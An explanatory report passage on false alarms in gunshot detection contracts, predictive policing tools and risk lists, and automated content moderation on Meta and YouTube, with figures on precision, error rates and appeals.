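The audits have not settled whether cities should keep using the sensors. In February 2025 New York's comptroller returned the police department's renewal contract because of procedural flaws, not the audit. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million. Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to renew a $2.1 million contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Bianchi and Lennon (2026) reported in *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* that the sensors in New Bedford, Massachusetts, were still running in August 2026 after the contract had expired, and that the city was in new talks with SoundThinking.

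Chicago went furthest when Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in early 2024 that the city would stop using ShotSpotter, which he called too expensive, ineffective and potentially prejudicial, according to HuffPost. The city has gone two years without it, and the council wants a replacement. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026) reported in June that some of the mayor's allies questioned whether the city needed any gunshot detector. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. The vote was 43–7, according to SoundThinking.

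## How often are predictions of crime wrong?

Gunshot sensors react to a noise that has already happened, but some police forces also use software that tries to predict crime. The software marks places to patrol or scores people on their risk of being involved in violence. Here, a false alarm is a marked place where police recorded no matching crime, or a flagged person who was not later involved in violence, whether or not police acted on the forecast.

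### From past reports to a patrol map

PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, became the best-known seller of place forecasts. Two of its co-founders helped to run a trial of the approach, which Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe step by step:

1. The software divides the area into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block.
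2. It collects the date, time, type and address of each relevant crime report from the past 365 days.
3. It gives every square a score.
4. It marks the 20 highest-scoring squares for each shift on a map, and officers visit them when they have time to spare.

The score is an estimate of how many crimes to expect in the square:

score = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of *θωe*^(−*ω* × time since the crime)

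The first term, *μ*, is the square's long-term crime rate. The second comes from earthquake models, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Here *θ* is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and *ω* controls how quickly the effect fades. If *θ* were 0.2 and the effect halved every week, a burglary would add 0.1 expected crimes to its square over the next week and 0.05 the week after.

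In practice, the long-term crime rate has the most influence on which squares are marked. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the marked squares reappeared the next day, and 62% were still on the map a month later. A street with no current crime can therefore stay marked for a long time because of a bad year in the past.

A hit is a crime of the predicted type that happens inside a marked square during the shift. The number of marked squares acts as the threshold. Marking 40 instead of 20 would catch more crimes but also send officers to more quiet streets.

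### Eighty forecasts a day in Plainfield

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), published jointly by The Markup and WIRED, tested Geolitica's crime forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts matched a crime that someone later reported, so more than 99.5% were false alarms.

For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reporters at The Markup compared Geolitica's forecasts from February to December 2018 with police records. They counted a forecast as correct if the type of crime, time and place all matched. Geolitica's boxes were about 500 feet wide, but the reporters used 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the company.

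| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of forecasts that were hits | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that a forecast matched | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

Much of the failure was inevitable because the software made 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the forecast types in 297 days, a little over one a day. Even if every crime had fallen inside two overlapping forecast boxes, more than 97% of the forecasts would have been false alarms. Weapon scanners have the same base-rate problem. When the police department in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the software, Geolitica warned that it "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

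Counting unreported crimes would still leave the hit rate low. A 2019 government survey found that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. If the same was true in Plainfield, and unreported crimes happened in the same places as reported ones, the hit rate for robbery and assault would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems fair for burglary but harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the enlarged boxes. About nine robbery-and-assault forecasts were active at any moment. They covered 2% of the city but matched 14% of those crimes, seven times as many as random boxes would. The 16 or so active burglary forecasts covered about 3% of the city and matched 7% of burglaries, about twice as many as chance, but that result rests on only eight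 burglaries.

Beating random boxes is an easy test, though, because officers already know which blocks have the most robberies. Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

Plainfield police captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Geolitica's website had quoted a Plainfield sergeant praising a forecast that came within ten feet of a restaurant robbery, but Guarino didn't know of the incident. Geolitica did not respond to the findings and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

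### The developers' own trial

Mohler and colleagues compared their software with crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The software and the analysts each chose 20 squares per shift. In some tests, police did not patrol the chosen squares, so patrols could not affect the result. The table shows the share of crimes that happened inside the squares in those tests.

| Area | Software | Analyst | Random squares |
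|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software beat the analysts everywhere, and it didn't need the three or four hours a day that the Kent analyst spent choosing squares. But these percentages are detection rates, while the headline figure for Plainfield is precision, which was also low in the developers' trial. In Southwest, 46 crimes fell inside about 4,680 squares marked over 117 days, so at most 1% of the squares contained a crime. In Maidstone, at most 2.6% did. Plainfield's software predicted 10% of the crimes it was meant to forecast, a higher detection rate than the software had in Los Angeles, but it also covered more of its city.

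The trial is better known for a second result, that patrols based on the software reduced crime by 7.4%. On each of 510 days, a random draw decided whether officers in three Los Angeles divisions received the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. The researchers found that crime was lower on days when officers spent more time in the software's squares. The effect for the analysts' squares was about half as large and not statistically significant.

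The 7.4% compares average patrols with an estimate of what would have happened without any. It isn't the difference between software days and analyst days, which seems to have been close to zero. In the Foothill division, where each method had 62 days, police recorded 346 crimes on software days and 347 on analyst days. The estimated effects of the two methods are also too uncertain to show which was larger. Officers have less spare time on days with many crimes, which could by itself make heavier patrols of the squares coincide with low crime.

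The seven researchers had reason to hope for a good result. Two had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and two worked for the police departments that took part. They disclosed the PredPol connections, and their figures are detailed enough for others to check.

### A month instead of a shift

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the research organisation RAND, examined a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. The police department built a model that used past property crimes, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Maps showed squares with a 40–60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. Three districts received these maps, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

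RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. In the first four months, property crime in two of those districts fell by 35% compared with their controls, but those two also put far more effort into the patrols than the third. Officers' hours later dropped by more than 60%, and the advantage disappeared. The department also never held the monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics. The trial therefore can't show whether the forecasts failed or the police didn't use them well enough.

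The trial may also have been too small to detect a real effect. *Was the pope to blame?*, a paper about another randomized trial, examines how such experiments can lack statistical power because crime is rare in small areas and short periods.

The table shows why the results of the three studies can't simply be ranked.

| | Los Angeles and Kent | Plainfield | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a square | 150 metres (492 feet) | 500 feet, widened to 600 for the count | 400 feet |
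| Period of a forecast | Usually 12 hours | 11 hours 15 minutes | A month |
| Crimes | Mainly burglary and vehicle crime | Robbery, assault, burglary, vehicle theft and gun crime | Property crime |
| Comparison | Analysts and random squares | Crime reports | Ordinary crime maps |
| Main measure | Share of crimes caught, and effect of patrols | Share of forecasts that were right | Change in crime |

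The length of the forecast period makes an especially large difference to the error rate. Suppose a square has a 60% chance of at least one property crime in a month, enough to be marked red in Shreveport. If those crimes are equally likely at any time, the chance of one during a single Plainfield shift is about 1.4%. A prediction of crime in that square would be wrong 40% of the time if judged over the month, and more than 98% of the time if judged over the shift. The monthly forecast looks much more accurate, but an officer can't use it to decide which night to be there.

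### Why a quiet street doesn't prove a mistake

If an officer parks on a street where software predicted crime and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officer may have scared off a burglar. Counting every such case as a false alarm would include correct predictions where the patrol prevented the crime.

The Markup excluded the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited, because patrols might have prevented the predicted crimes. It could do this because Plainfield had kept records of its patrols, which hardly any other department supplied. In 81 visited boxes with forecasts of robbery, assault or burglary, nobody later reported a matching crime. Effective patrols could explain this, but so could chance, since at Plainfield's hit rates one would expect less than one matching crime in 81 boxes.

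The Los Angeles trial offers a slightly better comparison. In Southwest, the squares marked by the software contained 4.7% of crimes when police did not patrol them and 3.9% when they did. Deterrence could explain the drop, but it is small enough to be chance. To get a clear answer, a police force would have to leave randomly chosen marked squares unpatrolled for a long time, which might be hard to explain to residents.

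False alarms about where crime will happen can also do harm. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early academic paper by Geolitica's founders, told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Patrols can also make a wrong forecast look right, because officers find crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Residents of each report 30 crimes a month, and each patrol finds two more. The police have ten patrols and, for historical reasons, start with six in North and four in South. From the second month, software sends all ten to whichever neighbourhood had more recorded crime the month before.

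| | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 6 | 4 | 42 | 38 |
| Month 2 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Month 3 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

By the second month, North seems to have two thirds more crime than South, and the records will keep supporting the software's choice as long as police follow it.

The loop depends on how the software allocates patrols and where the records come from. If it divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North would get 5.25 patrols in month 2, and recorded crime would be 40.5 in North and 39.5 in South. The gap would keep shrinking because residents' reports bring the figures closer to the truth. But if the records contained only crimes that officers found themselves, as is often the case with drug possession, the original 60–40 split would never be corrected. Sending every patrol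 to the top-ranked neighbourhood would then leave South with no recorded crime.

The Los Angeles forecasts used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Police mostly learn about these crimes from victims, so the feedback loop between patrols and predictions should have been fairly weak. Police did make more arrests in the marked squares, but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain. Mohler and colleagues still suggested adding patrol times and locations to future models. Plainfield's crime reports were more vulnerable because they included alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, so a firework could be recorded as an offence.

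### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people they considered at high risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated it for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The first version estimated who was likely to be a homicide victim, not who was likely to kill. It counted how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and added weaker links through a shared acquaintance. Staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence.

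Over the next year, 3 of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) died by homicide. That was more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record, so the model had found people at much higher risk. But it was wrong about the other 99.3%, and 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on the list. If being shot or arrested for a shooting counted as a correct prediction, the model would be right about 29 people on the list (6.8%), and the other 93% would still be false alarms.

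The developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement for such a rare event, but RAND did not check the figure, and neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model.

Saunders and colleagues matched people on the list with similar people who weren't on it and found no significant difference in their risk of being shot or killed. Those on the list were 50% more likely to have an officer record a contact with them and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the second figure is based on nine arrests. The police explained that officers had looked through the list for suspects after shootings.

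That explanation makes the arrests weak evidence that the predictions were right. If two men are equally likely to have fired a gun but police look first at the one on the list and arrest him, his arrest counts as a successful prediction. The list may also have helped officers solve real shootings. Only checking how the cases ended could distinguish these possibilities, and the study counted arrests, not convictions.

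The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department's risk-scoring programme had grown to cover everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. Most of the inputs to the scores came from arrests, whatever happened in court. Suppose police find a gun under a car seat and arrest both passengers. A court convicts one, and prosecutors drop the case against the other because the gun wasn't his. Both men would still have the same weapons arrest on their records, and the innocent man's score would rise as much as the guilty man's.

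Police also failed to update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who stayed out of trouble during that time kept their old score. Officers often misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while the police department's data listed 16.3% as confirmed members. Any officer could see the scores, and they appeared in arrest reports. People whom police had visited because of a high score could face harsher charges if they were later arrested.

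Police used the list partly to offer social services to people at risk. But Saunders and colleagues warn that false positives become "a huge problem" when the response is invasive or expensive, and Chicago also used the scores for harsher measures. The police ended the programme in November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants.

### Flagged for a D

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, looked for future offenders among schoolchildren. The Tampa Bay Times revealed in 2020 that the office had combined school records, child-welfare records and its own files to list 420 children who, according to its manual, could "fall into a life of crime". The system rated children in 16 categories. A single D grade, three absences in a quarter or having witnessed violence at home was enough for an "at risk" rating. The schools had more than 30,000 students, and far more than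 420 must have had a D, so getting on the list probably required more than one such rating.

Many offenders struggled at school or suffered abuse as children, but most children with these experiences never become serious offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, called the link between childhood trauma and crime "extremely weak" and said the method would flag a large group, most of whom would never get into serious trouble. Nobody has published what became of the 420 children, so the share who were wrongly flagged is unknown. A follow-up would also be hard to interpret, because Black students and students with disabilities in Pasco were twice as likely as others to face suspension or a referral to police, and extra attention from officers could add to their records.

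The sheriff's office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes, and that it also aimed to find children at risk of abuse, truancy or self-harm. It said only an analyst and officers stationed in schools could see the list. But the manual mentioned only future offending and encouraged those officers to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" in their relationships with students.

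The office kept a separate list based on criminal histories and social connections, and former deputies told the newspaper that they were ordered to visit the people on it repeatedly and look for reasons to arrest them. About one in ten people on the list was a teenager. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that Darlene Deegan, whose son was on the list, received repeated visits over three years and was fined $3,000 for minor code violations.

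Deegan and three others sued. In December 2024 the office agreed to pay them $105,000 (FOX 13, *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). It also admitted that the programme had violated their constitutional rights and pledged never to resume it, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement from their law firm.

### What the law bans

A programme like Pasco's would probably now be illegal in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to judge things such as someone's behaviour or reliability.

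The word "solely" leaves room for systems that combine a profile with other evidence. The Act also allows AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to the crime. Police can therefore use software to sort evidence about a known suspect, but not to pick out a child for bad grades and a violent home. A list like Chicago's would be harder to classify, because its scores came from a profile but staff adjusted the first version using other intelligence.

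Forecasts of where crime will happen generally fall outside the ban because they score streets rather than people. A system like Geolitica's could therefore remain legal even if 99% of its forecasts were wrong.

The ban doesn't apply to police in Britain, where forecasting is common. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 British police forces had used forecasting tools, 32 of them to forecast places and 11 to assess people. Amnesty wants Britain to ban these tools and argues that they repeat the biases in police records. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales to help police anticipate knife crime and other offences. It wants the map in operation by 2030.

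The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official data could better identify people likely to kill. The campaign group Statewatch uncovered the project, and The Guardian reported on it in April 2025. The ministry said the work was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction. Because murder is rare, nearly all of such a tool's warnings would be false alarms.

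## Why do platforms remove harmless photos, games and jokes?

Spam, nudity and threats, unlike murder, are common on Facebook and YouTube, so most of what those platforms remove probably does break their rules. But they remove so much that even a small error rate affects millions of people. Here, a false alarm means that a platform removed a post, closed an account or reported someone to the authorities over something harmless. An alert that a reviewer dismissed doesn't count.

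Large platforms combine software that compares each upload with images reviewers have already banned, classifiers that score images nobody has reviewed, and classifiers that score text.

### One wrong entry in an image bank

To avoid reviewing a banned picture again whenever someone uploads a copy, a platform converts the picture into a short string of data called a hash and stores the hash in a bank. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which summarize features such as the pattern of light and dark. These barely change when someone resizes the picture. The software treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ by less than a threshold.

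Matching seldom confuses two pictures that look different to a person. Its main weakness is that it repeats any mistake a reviewer made when adding a picture to the bank. Meta, which owns Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions. The board's ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how such a mistake was repeated in Colombia.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a parody of the national police crest in which three officers beat a figure on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, when it had been viewed three times, because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organizations. When the user appealed, Meta kept the post down under a different rule, against inciting violence. It later admitted both decisions were wrong.

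Other people had posted the same cartoon, and Meta received 215 appeals against its removal. It upheld 210 of them, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. An automatic system had alerted Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but nobody had acted on the alert when the Board took up the case a month later. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of copies removed.

Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank, but both may misread it. The appeals were a better safeguard, because the cartoon had already been judged harmless in 210 separate decisions.

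Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) says the company expected additional teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This suspends a banked image after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed. It would have caught the mistake with the cartoon early. Meta also puts harmless images in "ignore" banks so that the software leaves later copies alone. But it refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that separate figures could confuse people and that later checks correct some of the errors, though they had not corrected the one with the cartoon.

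### Onions, robots and paintball

Platforms can't use a bank of known images to recognize a new picture, so they also use image classifiers, which make the same kind of mistake as gun-detection cameras. The BBC's *Why some onions were too sexy for Facebook* reports that Facebook rejected a Canadian garden shop's advert for onion seeds as "overtly sexual". The picture showed onions in a wicker basket, some sliced. Facebook apologized and blamed its automated technology. The classifier had presumably learned to associate smooth, rounded, pale shapes with naked bodies.

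Platforms also mistakenly remove videos of staged violence. In August 2019 YouTube removed videos of robot combat, a hobby in which people build machines that smash each other, and told the owners they had broken its rule against making animals fight. It restored the videos after complaints.

Facebook's internal documents show that its software also makes the opposite mistake and misses real violence. According to Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* (2021), the software labelled cockfights as a car crash, and livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a car wash. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which relays The Wall Street Journal's report on the documents, adds that the cockfighting error puzzled Facebook's researchers for weeks. These errors have the same cause as false alarms.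 Video from a shooter's point of view looks much like paintball or a shooting game, so a lower threshold for flagging violence would catch more attacks but also interrupt more games.

Facebook's software missed the livestream of the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave the risk of false alarms as one reason. He wrote that if the system flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams, reviewers could miss the real attack among them. That September the company arranged to use footage from police firearms training in the United States and Britain, hoping to teach the software to recognize real shootings without also flagging films and games.

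### Black attacks white

Text classifiers can make mistakes when a word has a special meaning in one community. In June 2020 YouTube briefly blocked Antonio Radić's popular chess channel without giving a clear reason. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh and Rupak Sarkar, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that software had mistaken talk of black attacking white for racism.

The researchers ran two hate-speech classifiers on more than 680,000 comments from chess channels, then read 1,000 of the flagged comments. About 82% contained no hate speech. One classifier had been trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum, where "black" and "white" usually refer to people. The researchers didn't have access to YouTube's own software, so their experiment shows that classifiers can easily make this mistake, but not that it caused the block.

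In February 2019 YouTube closed several channels about the mobile game Pokémon Go, accusing their owners of posting sexual content involving minors. The owners suspected that the abbreviation "CP" was the cause. Players use it for "combat points", which measure a creature's strength, but it can also stand for child pornography. YouTube restored the channels.

Jokes are also difficult to judge because satire often repeats the opinion it mocks. In 2021 the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a meme in which a figure with a Turkish flag for a face sweats over two buttons. The buttons are labelled with the claims that the Armenian genocide is a lie and that the Armenians deserved it. The meme mocked the Turkish government, but Facebook had treated it as hate speech, which the second claim would be on its own. Training a classifier on more examples of hate speech wouldn't solve this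 problem, because the joke depends on the contradiction between the two claims.

### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account over "harmful content".

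Google reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, and San Francisco police opened an investigation. Police obtained the contents of his account, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address, both provided by Google, no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

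Matching can't have caused this alert, because the photographs were new. Since 2018 Google has also used a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images. Unlike the onion filter, this classifier may have correctly identified what the picture showed, but it couldn't detect why Mark had taken it. The doctor's records would have shown the reason.

A person at Google checks such images before the company reports them. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought he might have filmed a private family moment. These details make Google's suspicion more understandable, but the police had the whole account and found no crime in it.

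### How many child-abuse reports are mistaken

Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation between July and September 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). About 1.6 million concerned abuse images or videos that people had shared, and most of the others concerned adults' behaviour toward children. The total rose to more than 2.6 million the next quarter. Meta doesn't give the share of these reports that were correct, so the best evidence of their accuracy comes from the police who receive them.

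| | Germany, 2024 | Ireland, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received through NCMEC | 205,728 | 4,192 |
| Confirmed as relevant | 106,353 (52%), relevant under criminal law | 852 (20%), abuse material |
| Judged mistaken or irrelevant | 99,375 (48%), not relevant under criminal law | 471 (11%), false positives |
| Neither | 0 | 2,869 (68%) |

The German figures come from the Federal Criminal Police Office, and the Irish ones from police answers to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. The German 48% includes material that was legal in Germany but that the platform or American law may have banned, so it is not purely an error rate, though critics of scanning often cite it as one. Ireland's figures put precision between 20% and 89%, depending on what the unresolved reports contained. Neither country's police separated reports from matching and reports from classifiers. Matching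 with a well-kept bank should be much more precise, so the combined figures probably understate the precision of matching and overstate that of classifiers.

A 2023 European Commission report on the temporary law that lets companies scan private messages for child-abuse material found the available data insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies also have a legal reason to report doubtful cases, because American law fines them for knowingly failing to report apparent child-abuse material and largely protects them from lawsuits by people they report by mistake.

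### Banned from Instagram

A person who loses an account can also lose years of photos, a circle of friends or a business. In 2025 more than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans from Instagram or Facebook, many under Meta's rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes one of them, a 21-year-old woman in Texas, under the name Lucia. Instagram didn't tell her which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

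Human review didn't help a former teacher in London whom the BBC calls Ryan. A moderator reportedly upheld the finding in June that he had broken the rules on child exploitation, but in late July Instagram apologized and restored his account. He was banned again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

Meta admitted to wrongly banning some Facebook groups that June but denied a wider problem. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts linked to sexualized comments and images of children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, about 6,350 people would have been wrongly accused, enough for many true news stories even though 99% of the removals were correct. The complaints therefore show that mistakes happen and that Meta's appeals sometimes fail to correct them, but not how common the mistakes are.

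*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes further complaints from 2026. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost its accounts over alleged child-exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the software correctly flagged the post but wrongly attributed it to Rodney.

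By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta is instead relying more on AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June 2026. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than staff and caught 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times had asked about.

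If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, Roberts' figures would amount to a modest improvement. If staff made 1,000 removals and 900 were right, the new tools would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrong ones, raising the share of correct removals from 90% to about 92%. The claim doesn't cover the older tools, so it doesn't show how many wrongful bans they left in place.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports more than 750 public comments on the Board's first case about a permanent ban. Many came from people who said they had never posted anything like the child-exploitation content Meta had accused them of posting. The Board has no authority to hear their appeals, but it recommended that Meta give detailed reasons for bans, let users appeal in writing and have humans review borderline cases. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning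 Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the recommendations.

Bans can also affect political speech. In October 2026 Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and apologized. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Testing for bias would require data from Meta to compare wrongful bans among accounts of different political views, because a list of such cases can't show bias by itself.

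### What Meta says about its error rate

Meta publishes the most useful figures on the overall accuracy of moderation. In January 2025 it announced that it would focus its automatic searches on illegal and severe violations, and mostly wait for users to report the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate behind that decision, and the company has published updates since.

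| Period | Area | Meta's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Not stated | 10–20% of removals may have been mistakes, not counting large spam attacks |
| First quarter of 2025 | United States | Half as many mistakes as in late 2024 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | United States | Over 75% fewer mistakes a week than before the changes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide | Under 10% of removals mistaken on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram |
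| End of June 2026 | Worldwide | About 9% on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram |

The first and last rows may not be comparable, because the later figures seem to include ordinary spam. The American figures also count mistakes, not the share of removals that were mistaken. If Meta removed half as many posts and was no more careful, it would make half as many mistakes. Social Media Today made this objection to the 75% figure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and noted that Meta was acting on far less bullying than before.

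Meta's estimates of how often users see banned content stayed about the same in most categories through 2025. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity on Facebook then fell to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta blames on world events. Judging by these figures, Meta has reduced its mistakes without a general rise in harmful content, though it changed its labelling methods more than once over this period.

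Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed posts, according to its *Precision* (2025). Two people may label the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. The method is sound and better than anything the gun-detection vendors have published. But the labellers apply Meta's own rules, and no outsider checks their decisions. The measure also covers only removed content, so it doesn't show how many account bans were wrong.

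Even at 90% precision, platforms make many mistakes. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 573,000 a day, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. These removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted, the figure Meta prefers to cite, so a typical post is unlikely to be removed by mistake. Errors can also rise suddenly. A bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

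A single average can hide a very poor detector. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam in a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it correctly removed 92% of 390 million pieces of spam and 50% of 10 million posts for violence, its overall precision would be 91%, Facebook's current average, even though half of the posts removed for violence had broken no rule. Meta calculates precision for each category to count its mistakes, so it could publish those figures too.

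### Why successful appeals don't measure the error rate

The share of appeals that succeed overstates the rate of wrongful removals, because people who think they are innocent are more likely to appeal. The 98% success rate for appeals over the Colombian cartoon is for a single image and can't be applied to removals in general. The share of all removals that Meta later reverses understates the rate, because many people never appeal and reviewers reject some valid appeals.

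Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 50 of the wrong removals and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Reviewers decide 80% of the appeals in each group correctly, so they restore 40 harmless posts and 9 that broke the rules.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| True share of removals that were wrong | 10% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 52% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 4.9% |

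A platform could reduce the last figure to zero by abolishing appeals. Meta doesn't allow them where there are "extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and it restores some posts without an appeal, sometimes because circumstances have changed. Its count of restored posts therefore omits many mistaken removals and includes some posts that weren't removed by mistake.

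The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by language, which should show whether moderation works worse in smaller languages. But the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure errors. A platform that reports how often it reversed its software's decisions may seem more accurate than one that checks a random sample of them, because it finds fewer of its mistakes. The reports are therefore a poor basis for ranking platforms unless each report explains how the platform found its errors.

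The Act requires qualified staff to supervise appeals, and a platform can't decide them by automated means alone. If software rejected Camille Hanson's appeal in Portugal without this supervision, as her account suggests, Meta may have broken that rule.

### When removing too much is defensible

Platforms have good reason to accept many false alarms when they screen for the most serious content. Every copy of a child-abuse image harms the child in it again, while a platform can restore a wrongly blocked holiday photo within hours. Platforms also need to act quickly. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch attack video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, which no team of human reviewers could have done.

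The Oversight Board's ban case shows how a missed threat can put someone at risk. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta removed them only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board supported the account's permanent ban and said the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk".

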